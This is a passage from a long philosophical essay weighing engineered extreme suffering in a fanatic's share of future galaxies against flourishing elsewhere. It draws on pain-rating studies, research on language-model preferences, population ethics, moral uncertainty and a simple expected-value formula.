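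The best data on extreme pain come from people with cluster headaches, which are attacks of severe pain, often around one eye. Burish and colleagues (2021) asked 1,604 patients in several countries to rate the headaches from 0 to 10, along with any other severely painful conditions they had experienced. The table gives the average ratings reported in Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*.

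| Condition | Patients who rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 1,604 | 9.7 |
| Labour | 308 | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 30 | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 239 | 6.9 |
| Gallstones | 111 | 6.3 |
| Gunshot wound | 25 | 6.0 |
| Slipped disc | 261 | 5.9 |
| Migraine | 663 | 5.4 |
| Fibromyalgia | 63 | 5.2 |

The patients gave overall ratings from memory, so a particular attack could have been milder than 9.7. They all had cluster headaches, which probably set their idea of a 10. A woman who has never had a cluster headache might well rate labour above 7.2.

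Comparing ratings between people is a general problem in this research. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* gives the example of a person with fibromyalgia and a child with a scraped knee who both rate their pain as 7. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk and her colleagues try to solve this with magnitude matching, in which people compare their pain with an unrelated sensation, such as the brightness of a light. If two people see the light in roughly the same way, it can serve as a common measure. *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* concludes that older methods don't allow valid comparisons between people, and that newer ones are better but still need improvement.

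It is also unclear how these ratings correspond to intensity. If the scale is linear, a cluster headache at 9.7 is about a third more intense than labour at 7.2. But *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) argues that people compress a huge range of feeling into a few numbers, so that each step up multiplies the intensity. If each point doubled it, the headache would be nearly six times as intense as labour. The paper's evidence includes personal accounts, how the creators of pain scales describe them, patterns of brain activity and a pilot study in which people rated and compared their most extreme experiences. It concludes that the most intense pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones.

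If he is right, counting person-years could badly understate the suffering in a share whose owner chose the worst states. However, he finds the same long tail for bliss. We can't use the headache survey to determine which tail is longer, because it had no question about pleasure. Its scale was also too short to capture the worst pain, since 72% of respondents gave the maximum rating.

The ratings also raise a problem for the evolutionary argument. Gunshot wounds kill people and cluster headaches generally don't, yet the patients rated the headaches far more painful, which is not what we would expect if evolution matched pain to danger. A defender could reply that evolution tuned the pain system only for the injuries our ancestors commonly suffered, and that a cluster headache is a malfunction of that system. This seems plausible, but it means that a malfunction alone can produce pain well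 beyond any useful level, and somebody who set out to produce pain could presumably go further still.

Human ratings are weak evidence about engineered minds, because they describe a few states of one kind of brain, which evolved under constraints that an engineer wouldn't have. People faint, go into shock or die, which limits how long the worst pain can last, and they get used to nearly every pleasure. Removing those limits would extend the range of experience at both ends by unknown amounts.

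### Building a mind that suffers

Knutsson points out that even if optimised hardware could produce as much pleasure as pain, the hardware for pain might take fewer resources or be easier to create. Shulman compares only what the finished machines use, so the comparison leaves out what it takes to build them.

An owner of galaxies would need far less energy to design something than to run it. Suppose the owner of a 1% share, equal to about 10^18 Suns, used the entire output of one Sun for research for a million years. That would be one part in 10^22 of the energy available to the owner over ten billion years. Once the design worked, the owner could copy it everywhere. A harder design problem would therefore make a real difference only if nobody ever solved it, or if the owner settled for something much worse than the best design.

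*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety project on present-day AI, offers a small hint about design. The researchers searched for inputs that language models like as much as possible. They trained one program to write text that a model would prefer to almost anything else, and adjusted images pixel by pixel for the same purpose. They call the results "euphorics". One was a paragraph about warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. To get "dysphorics", the inputs that models most dislike, they ran the same procedure with little changed except the sign of the objective.

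The Center accepts that the models may not feel anything. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) doubts that such research has found even the functional equivalents of pleasure and pain, which are states that do the same job whether or not anyone feels them. In one of the main tests, a model read two conversations, presented as its own, and chose the one that had made it happier. Its answer might instead reflect a preference, a judgement that one conversation was better, or the role of a cheerful assistant. Models also rated single conversations from 1 to 7, and these ratings agreed only moderately with their choices (average correlation 0.47).

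Williams makes a similar point about work at Anthropic by Sofroniew and colleagues, who recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity as it read stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions. The main dimension along which the emotions varied had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant they are. This resembles Moen's single dimension, but the model may simply have learned from human writing that joy and grief are opposites. It used the same internal patterns for the feelings of users and fictional characters as for those of the assistant it was playing.

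The symmetry in these experiments is in the search. Someone who can reliably measure how a mind feels, and change the mind in response, can push the measurement up or down with equal ease. Developing such a measure is the hard part, and the measure would help the fanatic and the benevolent owner equally.

Happy minds might still take longer to design than miserable ones. A decent engineer, unlike a cruel one, wouldn't want to create thousands of miserable minds by accident while looking for a happy one, and so would have to search slowly or stop. Given millions of years, though, a slower search would hardly change the totals.

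### Flourishing as a product of several factors

A stronger argument that suffering is easier to produce starts from how many things a good future needs. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) argue that a future can seem wonderful to everyone living in it and still fall far short of the best possible future. Its people might ban the most valuable goods or misjudge what makes a life go well. They might treat digital minds as property, or give them so much political power that human values disappear. On many moral views, one such mistake could lose most of the value the future could have had.

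They model this by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five, perhaps happiness, freedom, variety, fair treatment of digital minds and good use of resources. If a future scores half marks on all of them, its value is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or about 3% of the maximum. Adding up the factors and taking the average would have given 50%. A single failure can do the same damage. A future with 0.9 on four of the factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but its value is again about 3%.

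Moorhouse and MacAskill also let each factor vary randomly and independently between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value of a future is about 0.03. Half of futures fall below 0.01, a quarter exceed 0.034, and only one in a thousand exceeds about 0.48.

Those figures depend on the factors being independent, which they probably aren't. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about freedom and resources. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average value rises from 3% to 17%. The choice to multiply the scores affects the result even more. Somebody who thinks happiness is still worth a great deal without variety or freedom should give those factors a minimum well above zero, which would shrink the losses.

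The model also doesn't directly measure suffering. None of its factors can go below zero, so the worst possible future scores 0, the same as an empty universe, while a future full of torture would need a negative score. A low score also doesn't have to mean that anyone has a bad life. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one comment warns against assuming that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value must be barren or hollow. Our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

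### How many things extreme suffering needs

Suffering also has requirements. The victim must be able to feel, and the feeling must be unpleasant, intense and lasting, so the victim mustn't go numb, pass out or die. A large total also requires many victims. If only feelings count, flourishing has the same five requirements, with "pleasant" in place of "unpleasant". Scoring half on each requirement and multiplying the scores would give 3% of the maximum in either case, so there would be no asymmetry.

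If a good life needs more than pleasant feelings, flourishing is in one respect harder to produce than suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which are in constant bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. People who think wellbeing is simply pleasant experience would consider this future close to ideal, while those who think friendship, knowledge and achievement are also essential would say it had lost almost everything of value. But if the machines were in constant agony instead, hardly anybody would think that their lack of friendship and knowledge stopped it from being terrible.

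Suppose that suffering and flourishing share three requirements, and flourishing needs two more. If each requirement is half met and the scores multiply, suffering reaches 1/8 of its maximum and flourishing reaches 1/32. The same resources then produce four times as much suffering as flourishing, relative to the maximum for each. With ten extra requirements instead of two, the ratio would be about a thousand. We can't say which ratio is closer to the truth without deciding what a good life consists of, so the factual question can't be entirely separated from ethics.

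People's lives today show a milder version of the same pattern. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine someone whose life is going well in every way except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem may lower their wellbeing from near the best to about average. Loving friends and an interesting job seldom raise the wellbeing of someone in severe pain by as much, because the pain remains.

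Fanatics might make their own task harder by adding requirements. A retributivist may insist that the victims are guilty, know why they are suffering and are the very people who committed the crimes. A regime could fail to meet most of these requirements and still cause suffering. If it punished the wrong people, or made copies that were not really the original sinners, it would fail by its own standards, but the punishment would be just as painful for the victims. The suffering would disappear only if the victims could not feel, and a good future made of digital minds also requires minds that can feel.

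This seems to be the best reason to think suffering is easier to produce than flourishing. It depends on a good future being easy to get wrong in ways that a cruel one isn't, and would hold even if pain were no more intense than pleasure and took just as many resources to produce. It doesn't apply to a benevolent owner who wants only happiness and knows how to create it.

### How many people are trying

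Far more people want happiness than misery. Parents want their children to be happy, and most people would rather strangers were happy too. Even in the survey on eternal punishment, most people in every country failed the joint test, and many of those who passed it presumably want most people to have good lives. MacAskill expects people to pass up chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

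Whether suffering is easier to produce than flourishing matters a great deal for the future as a whole, but it doesn't change what one fanatical owner can do. If both take the same resources to produce, and 99 owners want flourishing for every one who wants suffering, far more resources would go toward flourishing. But only the fanatical owner's wishes count inside that owner's borders, unless the neighbours can buy the owner off or intervene. A million more people who want happiness would add happiness elsewhere without helping the victims.

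People can also want happiness without wanting to fill galaxies with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if everyone received an equal share of space, many resources might go to people who had no use for them. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, in which many readers would see little left to improve. At the efficiency of current AI chips, a star like the Sun could power about 4 × 10^23 minds. Even if each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had a common-sense utopia, a fanatic who devoted one star to suffering could run about 200 times as many minds as there were people in all the utopias combined.

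Flourishing could just as easily exceed suffering if the fanatic is satisfied with punishing 80 million people and one neighbour wants as many flourishing minds as possible. A few owners who always want more could therefore determine whether there is more suffering or more flourishing, even if nearly everyone else wanted happiness and stopped at a comfortable amount of it.

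## How to weigh suffering in one share against flourishing in the rest

Suppose people flourish in 99% of the reachable galaxies, and a fanatic has filled the other 1% with minds in extreme pain. Two people could agree on every fact about who exists and what they feel, and still disagree about whether this future is better than an empty universe.

To compare the main positions, let an empty universe have a value of 0, and a universe in which every galaxy flourishes as much as possible a value of 1. If good and bad add up in proportion to the resources behind them, the flourishing galaxies contribute 0.99. The fanatic's galaxies subtract 0.01 times the exchange rate *r*, which is how bad a unit of resources devoted to suffering is relative to how good a unit devoted to the best flourishing is. The total is

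V = 0.99 − 0.01r,

which is above zero if *r* is below 99. The exchange rate depends both on how much suffering or flourishing a galaxy can produce and on how much each matters morally. The calculations below assume that a galaxy can produce equal amounts of either, so *r* is purely a moral weight.

Some forecasts are much more optimistic than 99 to 1. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor mention that some well-known figures in the effective altruism movement privately expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too confident, because there may be many sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet.

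### Adding up happiness and suffering

The simplest approach is to add up everyone's wellbeing, counting suffering as negative. Greaves and Ord call this the Total View in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. In its symmetric form, a unit of suffering cancels a unit of happiness, whoever experiences them. Then *r* = 1 and V = 0.98, so the future is almost as good as possible. Half of the missing 0.02 is the suffering, and the other half is the flourishing that the fanatic's galaxies could have contained.

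Critics argue that anyone who lets happiness cancel suffering in this way must accept what the Center for Reducing Suffering and others call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any paradise, however large, the Total View implies that a world with vast numbers of people in terrible suffering would be better if it also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid this, because a larger number of barely good lives would still outweigh the suffering.

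A defender can reply that someone could reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion and still think the 99-to-1 future is better than nothing, because the people in the flourishing galaxies have wonderful lives. Rival theories also have serious problems. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) describes a series of impossibility theorems, each proving that no theory can satisfy all the principles in some list of plausible principles about populations. An ugly implication is therefore not enough to rule out a theory, but the theorems hardly make it easier to believe that a stranger's pleasure cancels someone's torture.

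### Giving suffering extra weight

Many people think preventing suffering is more important than creating an equal amount of happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks readers to compare giving a surgery patient an anaesthetic with giving someone a drug that causes equally intense pleasure. It also asks whether readers would leave some patients in pain to enhance the pleasure of a thousand Buddhist monks who are already perfectly serene. It cites Caviola and colleagues (2022), who found that people tend to weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, especially when they judge whole possible worlds.

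The value of a mixed future depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets. In draft work that takes several moral views into account, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. The 99-to-1 future would then be worth 0.95 at a weight of 4 and 0.89 at a weight of 10. At a weight of 1,000, it would be worth about −9, much worse than an empty universe.

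Moderate weights could also make the total negative if suffering is easier to produce than happiness. If a galaxy can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, and suffering matters ten times as much, then *r* = 100 and V = −0.01.

It is hard to say why suffering should get a weight of 10 rather than 100, yet the choice can determine whether this future is better than nothing. Someone who gives suffering extra weight can reply that many real comparisons are imprecise. A doctor can be sure that a broken leg is worse than a headache without knowing how many headaches would be equally bad. This is a fair defence of extra weight in general, but a person whose range of plausible weights includes 99 still can't tell whether this future is better than nothing.

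People may choose the patient in the anaesthetic example because the patient needs help and the monks don't, rather than because they give suffering more weight than pleasure. And even if no human pleasure could match the pain of surgery, an engineered one might.

### Suffering that nothing can offset

Some philosophers reject any finite weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes Karl Popper, who wrote in 1945 that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. It also describes Clark Wolf's view that happiness is good in itself but can't cancel suffering.

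A more limited position applies only to the worst suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) defines a threshold view on which some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. On this view, the 99-to-1 future is worse than an empty one, and so is a future in which everyone in every galaxy flourishes except one person who lives such a life.

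Mogensen doesn't endorse the view, but he shows that it follows from two claims that many people would accept:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are only just not worth living.

We have agreed that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a trillion slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts what we agreed. One tortured life also outweighs any number of wonderful lives, because enough slightly bad lives would outweigh the wonderful ones, and one tortured life is worse than all of those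 slightly bad lives.

The proof also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Mogensen considers giving up the first assumption, but this helps very little, because there would still be some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, that no amount of happiness could offset. The fanatic's 1% share could hold far more victims than that.

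People sometimes support the threshold view with Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*. Omelas is a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave for ever. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child and they don't want to be complicit. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to make the world better. Mogensen then imagines a different child, who suffers in a distant country for unrelated reasons and can be rescued only by destroying Omelas. He doesn't find it obvious that anyone should destroy the city in that case.

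The fanatic's victims could resemble either child. If the fanatic reached 1% of the galaxies first, flourishing in the rest doesn't depend on the victims' suffering. But if the other owners gave up that 1% in exchange for peace, knowing what the fanatic would do with it, their position is closer to that of the citizens of Omelas.

The threshold view's greatest difficulty is that it seems to make extinction desirable. Some future person will almost certainly have a life below the threshold, so on this view it would be better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen suggests two replies. The threshold could be so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. And the view only ranks outcomes, so someone who accepts it might still have other strong reasons to preserve humanity. The first reply doesn't help with the 99-to-1 future, because the fanatic is deliberately trying to make lives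 as bad as possible.

People who care only about reducing suffering have practical reasons not to seek an empty world. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that they benefit from cooperating with people who have other values. Another civilisation might also settle the same galaxies and cause more suffering there. These are good reasons not to try to end the world today, but they don't make the 99-to-1 future better than a universe that would stay empty.

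*Comparing repugnant conclusions*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, discusses a different problem. If every pain counts and happiness counts for nothing, an enormous population of extremely happy people who each feel one slight pain could be worse than a small hell, because the slight pains add up. Proponents of the threshold view can avoid this conclusion by holding that no number of mild pains is as bad as torture.

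Critics say this denial comes from scope neglect, our inability to grasp very large numbers. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, responds that there is an opposite bias, intensity neglect. Someone who has never experienced torture may fail to grasp how bad it is, just as they fail to grasp how bad a trillion headaches are. Both biases seem real, and it's unclear which is stronger.

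Anyone who wants to avoid the threshold view has to deny one of Mogensen's two claims or an assumption of his proof. Proponents of the Total View deny that any number of tortured lives is worse than every number of slightly bad ones. Others could hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. One such theory gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The trivial score matters only when the deep scores are equal or nearly equal. The fanatic's victims would presumably have very negative deep scores, so no number of trivial pleasures could outweigh their suffering, but the deep goods in the other galaxies could. The answer would again depend on a finite exchange rate.

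### When happy lives don't count in favour of creation

A couple who know that their child would live in constant agony have a strong moral reason not to conceive. Most people don't think that a couple whose child would be happy have a similarly strong duty to conceive. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) states this as a rule about choosing between creating some people and creating nobody. We ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may create people who would certainly have good lives but don't have to.

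The rule doesn't cover a future with both kinds of life, so it needs a theory behind it. Under the best-known theory, we should minimise harm. An option harms a person who would exist under it by as much as they could have been better off under another option, with non-existence counted as zero. In the empty universe, nobody exists, so nobody is harmed. In the 99-to-1 future, the happy people aren't harmed, but every victim is, because they would have been better off not existing. Under this theory, we should therefore choose the empty universe, even if there were only one victim.

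Thomas rejects this theory, partly because of a case in which we are deciding whether to create a woman called Eve. If a tossed coin lands heads or tails, her life will have a value of 100. If it lands on its edge, which is very unlikely, her life will have a value of −1. Creating Eve carries a tiny chance of harm and not creating her carries none, so if we minimise expected harm, we must not create her, and by the same reasoning nobody should ever have children.

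Thomas proposes fixing this by judging a life by its expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Eve's life is very good in expectation, so we may create her. If each new person in the 99-to-1 future had the same 99% chance of flourishing and 1% chance of torment, each life would be good in expectation at an exchange rate below 99, and creating these people would be permissible but not required. But if the fanatic builds minds specifically for punishment, those minds never had a chance of living in a flourishing galaxy, so their lives are certain to be bad from the start.

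In a passage quoted in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, MacAskill asks why creating a flourishing life shouldn't be good if creating a life of suffering is bad. Supporters of the Asymmetry usually answer that a miserable person exists and has a complaint, while a happy person who was never born misses nothing. But the same reasoning implies that we have no reason to prefer a universe full of happy people to a lifeless one, at least for the sake of those people. Many people find that harder to believe than the Asymmetry. The *Critique* faults MacAskill's book for not addressing whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. That issue is more important for the 99-to-1 future, since a person could agree that happy lives are worth creating and still deny that they make up for torture.

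### When extra good counts for almost nothing

So far, the flourishing in 99% of the galaxies has counted for 99 times as much as the flourishing in 1%. Many people doubt that size matters this much. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people. Common sense suggests that we should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good that future would be. But if value grows in proportion to resources, a universe with 10^22 such societies would easily be worth the gamble.

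A theory can avoid this by putting an upper limit on value. One simple formula is

v(x) = x / (1 + x),

where x is the amount of good, measured in common-sense utopias. One utopia has a value of 0.5, nine have a value of 0.9 and 99 have a value of 0.99. No number of them reaches 1.

The suffering in the fanatic's share could enter this formula in several ways. Let G be the total good and B the total bad, and suppose for simplicity that each star system contains either one utopia or suffering as bad as a utopia is good. With 10^22 star systems in reach, the 99-to-1 future has G = 9.9 × 10^21 and B = 10^20. The table compares this future with one in which only one star system contains suffering.

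| What has a limit | Formula | One star system suffers | 1% of star systems suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad, separately | v(G) − v(B) | 0.5 | Barely above 0 |
| Good minus bad, jointly | v(G − B) | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Good only | v(G) − B | About 0 | About −10^20 |

If good and bad have separate but equal limits, the 99-to-1 future is hardly better than an empty universe, because both have almost reached their limits and nearly cancel. If the limit on bad is twice the limit on good, the total falls to about −1, on a scale where the limit on good is 1. If a single limit applies to good minus bad, the fanatic's galaxies make almost no difference, because the remaining good is far more than enough to approach the limit. If only good has a limit, suffering in one star system cancels all the good in the universe, and suffering in 1% of the galaxies makes the total overwhelmingly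 bad.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that separate totals are the more natural choice. A joint limit leads to what they call "scale-tipping". Suppose that the good and bad in a million galaxies cancel exactly. Adding one utopia around one star would then raise the value of the whole future from 0 to 0.5. It's hard to believe that one solar system could matter so much.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also calls it implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get, and gives an example. Suppose the solar system is about to fill with beings in excruciating pain. A new technology might end civilisation painlessly first, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If that is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if it is more than 90% likely to work. (The paper prints a figure of 0.1, which must be meant as the chance of failure.) But if badness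 had a limit and we were already close to it, almost any chance of success would be enough, because the extra victims would add very little badness.

The last row of the table covers views on which good has a limit and bad doesn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. But *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that, on this view, the expected value of human survival is negative if there is more than about one chance in 10^22 that someone will fill the whole reachable universe with suffering. The threshold view has a similar implication, although it allows a small amount of extreme suffering to be outweighed.

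These results change again if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, including any aliens. The universe may already contain so much good and bad that everything humanity could add would change its total value only slightly. A short enough piece of a curve is almost a straight line, so the 99-to-1 future would have roughly the value it has without any limits. But then the value of our choices would depend on how well distant aliens and ancient societies lived. Mogensen quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

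A theory that limits only the value of the difference humanity makes avoids this dependence. But it can prefer one gamble to another that offers better prospects for the universe as a whole.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible theories are "fussy", meaning that very few futures come close to the best. But the theories differ in what a near-best future requires. On the Total View, nearly all the galaxies must be put to the best use, and the 99-to-1 future easily meets this requirement, with a score of 0.98. The same future fails with separate totals, because there must then be almost no suffering anywhere.

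### Whether strangers' happiness can compensate a victim

A visit to the dentist is worth the pain because the same person avoids toothache later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that utilitarians apply this reasoning across different people's lives. Critics object that this treats humanity as if it were a single person. When some minds are in agony and others in distant galaxies are happy, nobody experiences both the harm and the benefit, and the victims may never learn that those galaxies exist.

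Defenders of aggregation can point out that every large society already accepts severe suffering for some people in exchange for benefits to others. Governments could prevent most road deaths by limiting all vehicles to walking pace, but they don't because millions of people would lose time and convenience. Some of the people who die in crashes suffer terribly, and other people's faster journeys don't compensate them. Governments also approve vaccines that cause severe reactions in very few people. Anyone who held that one person's gain could never justify another's loss would have to oppose nearly every public policy.

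However, these policies differ from the fanatic's share in important ways. Most people who die on the roads have benefited from roads throughout their lives. They faced a low risk of harm and might have chosen the same speed limits. Nobody intended their deaths, and governments try to prevent them. A mind created for torment gets none of the benefits and has no chance of a good life, while its owner works to make its suffering worse.

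The reply therefore works against a ban on all such trades, but not against an objection to this particular one. A utilitarian could accept these differences and still think the future is better than nothing. Weighing one person's suffering against another's happiness doesn't require pretending the victim has been compensated. One can think a future is good overall and also that its victims have suffered an unforgivable wrong.

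### What to do when unsure which theory is right

Few people can be certain of any of these theories. Greaves and Ord favour treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each theory, we multiply the value it assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is correct, then add up the results.

This can give an unlikely theory a lot of influence if it implies that more is at stake. Greaves and Ord compare the Total View with a theory on which only people who already exist matter, using the example of a costly project to settle 100,000 planets. On their assumptions, the Total View favours the project 100 million times as strongly as the other theory opposes it. They say that the Total View "overpowers" its rival, so even someone who gave it only a one-in-a-million chance of being right should support the project.

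The Total View doesn't automatically outweigh other theories in every large universe. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) points out that asymmetric views are also unbounded. If the 99-to-1 future contains more galaxies, both flourishing and suffering increase, so a theory that focuses on suffering can outweigh the others.

Suppose that someone is 99% sure that suffering and happiness have equal weight, and gives a 1% chance to the view that suffering counts a million times as much. If both theories agree on how good a flourishing galaxy is, the average exchange rate is

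0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001.

The value of the 99-to-1 future is then about −99, even though this person is nearly certain that it is 0.98.

We could instead assume that the theories agree on how bad a galaxy of suffering is. On the extreme theory, a galaxy of flourishing then has only a millionth of the value that it has on the symmetric one. Averaged over both theories, it has 0.99 of its full value, and the total is

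0.99 × 0.99 − 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.97.

The person's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the future comes out terrible in one and excellent in the other. Saying that suffering counts a million times as much as happiness leaves open whether suffering is enormously important or happiness hardly matters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it's plausible that utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering agree about how bad suffering is and disagree only about happiness. This supports the second calculation, in which the 99-to-1 future is better than nothing unless one is about 99% sure that happiness has no value. The threshold view is harder to fit in, because someone who holds it could agree with a utilitarian about ordinary pleasures and pains and disagree only about torture. If we match the theories on those ordinary experiences, torture becomes infinitely bad on the threshold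 view, and even the smallest chance that the view is right decides the comparison.

They also use a choice between two plans to show how much the method of comparing theories matters. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. When they assume that all theories agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. When they instead match the theories in pairs, on whatever each pair seems to agree about, the ambitious plan is much better than the cautious one. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, draws the general lesson that one can't argue straightforwardly from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions.

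If an unlikely theory dominates a decision, something may be wrong with the method. Greaves and Ord say that a tiny chance that it is good to set cats on fire shouldn't affect what anyone does. They compare such cases to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet, relying on you not being certain that he is lying. But they also point out that people sensibly insure their homes against unlikely disasters. A theory that informed people take seriously and that has perhaps a 1% chance of being right seems more like a house fire than a mugging. By that standard, the view that reducing suffering has strong priority deserves some influence, but a one-in-a-trillion chance that suffering is infinitely bad probably shouldn't decide everything.

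Another approach is to imagine a moral parliament, in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Delegates with 1% of the seats can't overrule everyone else merely by claiming higher stakes, but they can bargain for what they care about most. Althaus and Gloor expect that reducing suffering would get many votes in such a parliament, because delegates who also value happiness still want less suffering.

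The delegates would disagree about whether the 99-to-1 future is better than an empty universe, but all of them would prefer the same future with the fanatic's galaxies left empty. Leaving those galaxies empty would raise the future's value only from 0.98 to 0.99 for a symmetric utilitarian, but from about −9 to 0.99 for someone who gives suffering a weight of 1,000. The delegates would mainly disagree about how much flourishing to give up, or how much risk of war to accept, to prevent the suffering.

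## The expected value of dividing the future or fighting for all of it

How much we should give up to keep galaxies away from fanatics depends on what everyone would do with their galaxies. In the 99-to-1 future, the fanatic devotes a whole share to cruelty and everyone else makes the best possible use of theirs. Neither assumption is likely to hold, and relaxing them can make the fanatic's share matter far more or far less.

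### A formula for a divided future

A simple formula can illustrate this. Suppose fanatics hold a share *f* of all resources and spend a fraction *s* of it on suffering. Each unit spent that way is *r* times as bad as the best flourishing is good. The other owners achieve a fraction *q* of the value they could have achieved. If an empty universe is worth 0 and the best possible one is worth 1, the total is

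V = (1 − f)q − f s r.

The formula treats whatever else the fanatics do with their share as worth nothing. The total is zero when the bad in their share exactly cancels the good in all the others, which happens at the break-even share:

f = q / (q + s r).

| How well the others do (q) | Fraction of the fanatics' share spent on suffering (s) | Exchange rate (r) | Break-even share | Total value if fanatics hold 1% |
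|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | About 5% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 100 | About 0.05% | −0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | About 83% | 0.05 |

At an exchange rate of 1, a galaxy used for cruelty cancels the good of a galaxy used perfectly. If the other owners use their galaxies perfectly, the fanatics need half the universe to cancel all the good. If the others achieve only 5% of what they could, the fanatics need only about 5%. Fanatics who use a 1% share entirely for cruelty subtract 0.01 from the total in either case, where 1 is the value of a perfectly used universe. This cancels about 1% of the good in the first case and about 20% in the second.

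Mediocre use of the other shares therefore makes a small cruel share matter far more in proportion, but it also leaves a lot of room for improvement. If the other owners went from achieving 5% to achieving 10%, they would add about 0.05, five times what ending the cruelty would add. At an exchange rate of 100, ending the cruelty becomes the higher priority because it would add 1.0, as much as turning an empty universe into the best possible one. At that rate, if the other owners achieved only 5%, cruelty in ten million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would be enough to cancel everything good in the rest.

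The 83% in the last row is the break-even share for fanatics who spend only a hundredth of what they own on suffering. If their own people lived as well on the rest as everybody else does, the total would be positive even with the fanatics owning the whole universe. If they treated their own people badly, the break-even share would be lower than 83%.

Anyone unsure about *s* and *r* should average their product across the possible cases, and a small chance of a very bad case can dominate that average. For example, if *s r* has a 99% chance of being 0.01 and a 1% chance of being 100, its average is about 1. The break-even share is then about 5%, compared with 83% in the most likely case.

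The value of 0.05 for *q* is loosely based on an estimate by William MacAskill. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill used to think the future, given survival, would achieve less than 1% of its possible value on average. He now expects 5 to 10%, partly because people who want different things might strike deals that give them all most of what they want.

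His estimate averages over every future in which humanity survives, including those where fanatics do terrible things, so it isn't exactly *q*, and subtracting the fanatics' cruelty from it would count that cruelty twice. If 5% were the average after subtracting 0.01 for cruelty in a 1% share, the other owners would have to be achieving about 6%. The average could also be 5% either because everyone does a little good with their galaxies or because there is a one-in-twenty chance of a near-perfect future and all other futures are worth nothing.

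### A sure share or a chance of everything

Suppose the rivals fight instead, and the winner takes everything. If the fanatics' chance of winning equals the share they would have got in a division, the expected value is

(1 − f) × q + f × (−s r),

which is the same as for the division. A fanatic who owns 1% of the galaxies causes a hundredth of the possible suffering for certain. One with a 1% chance of owning them all will probably cause none, but might cause a hundred times as much.

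Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that a side that cares only about the average outcome can treat a chance *p* of winning the universe as sure ownership of a universe *p* times the size. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips competes with one that wants only staples. If the paperclip agent is twice as powerful, neither has any reason to prefer a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third over a fight with those odds.

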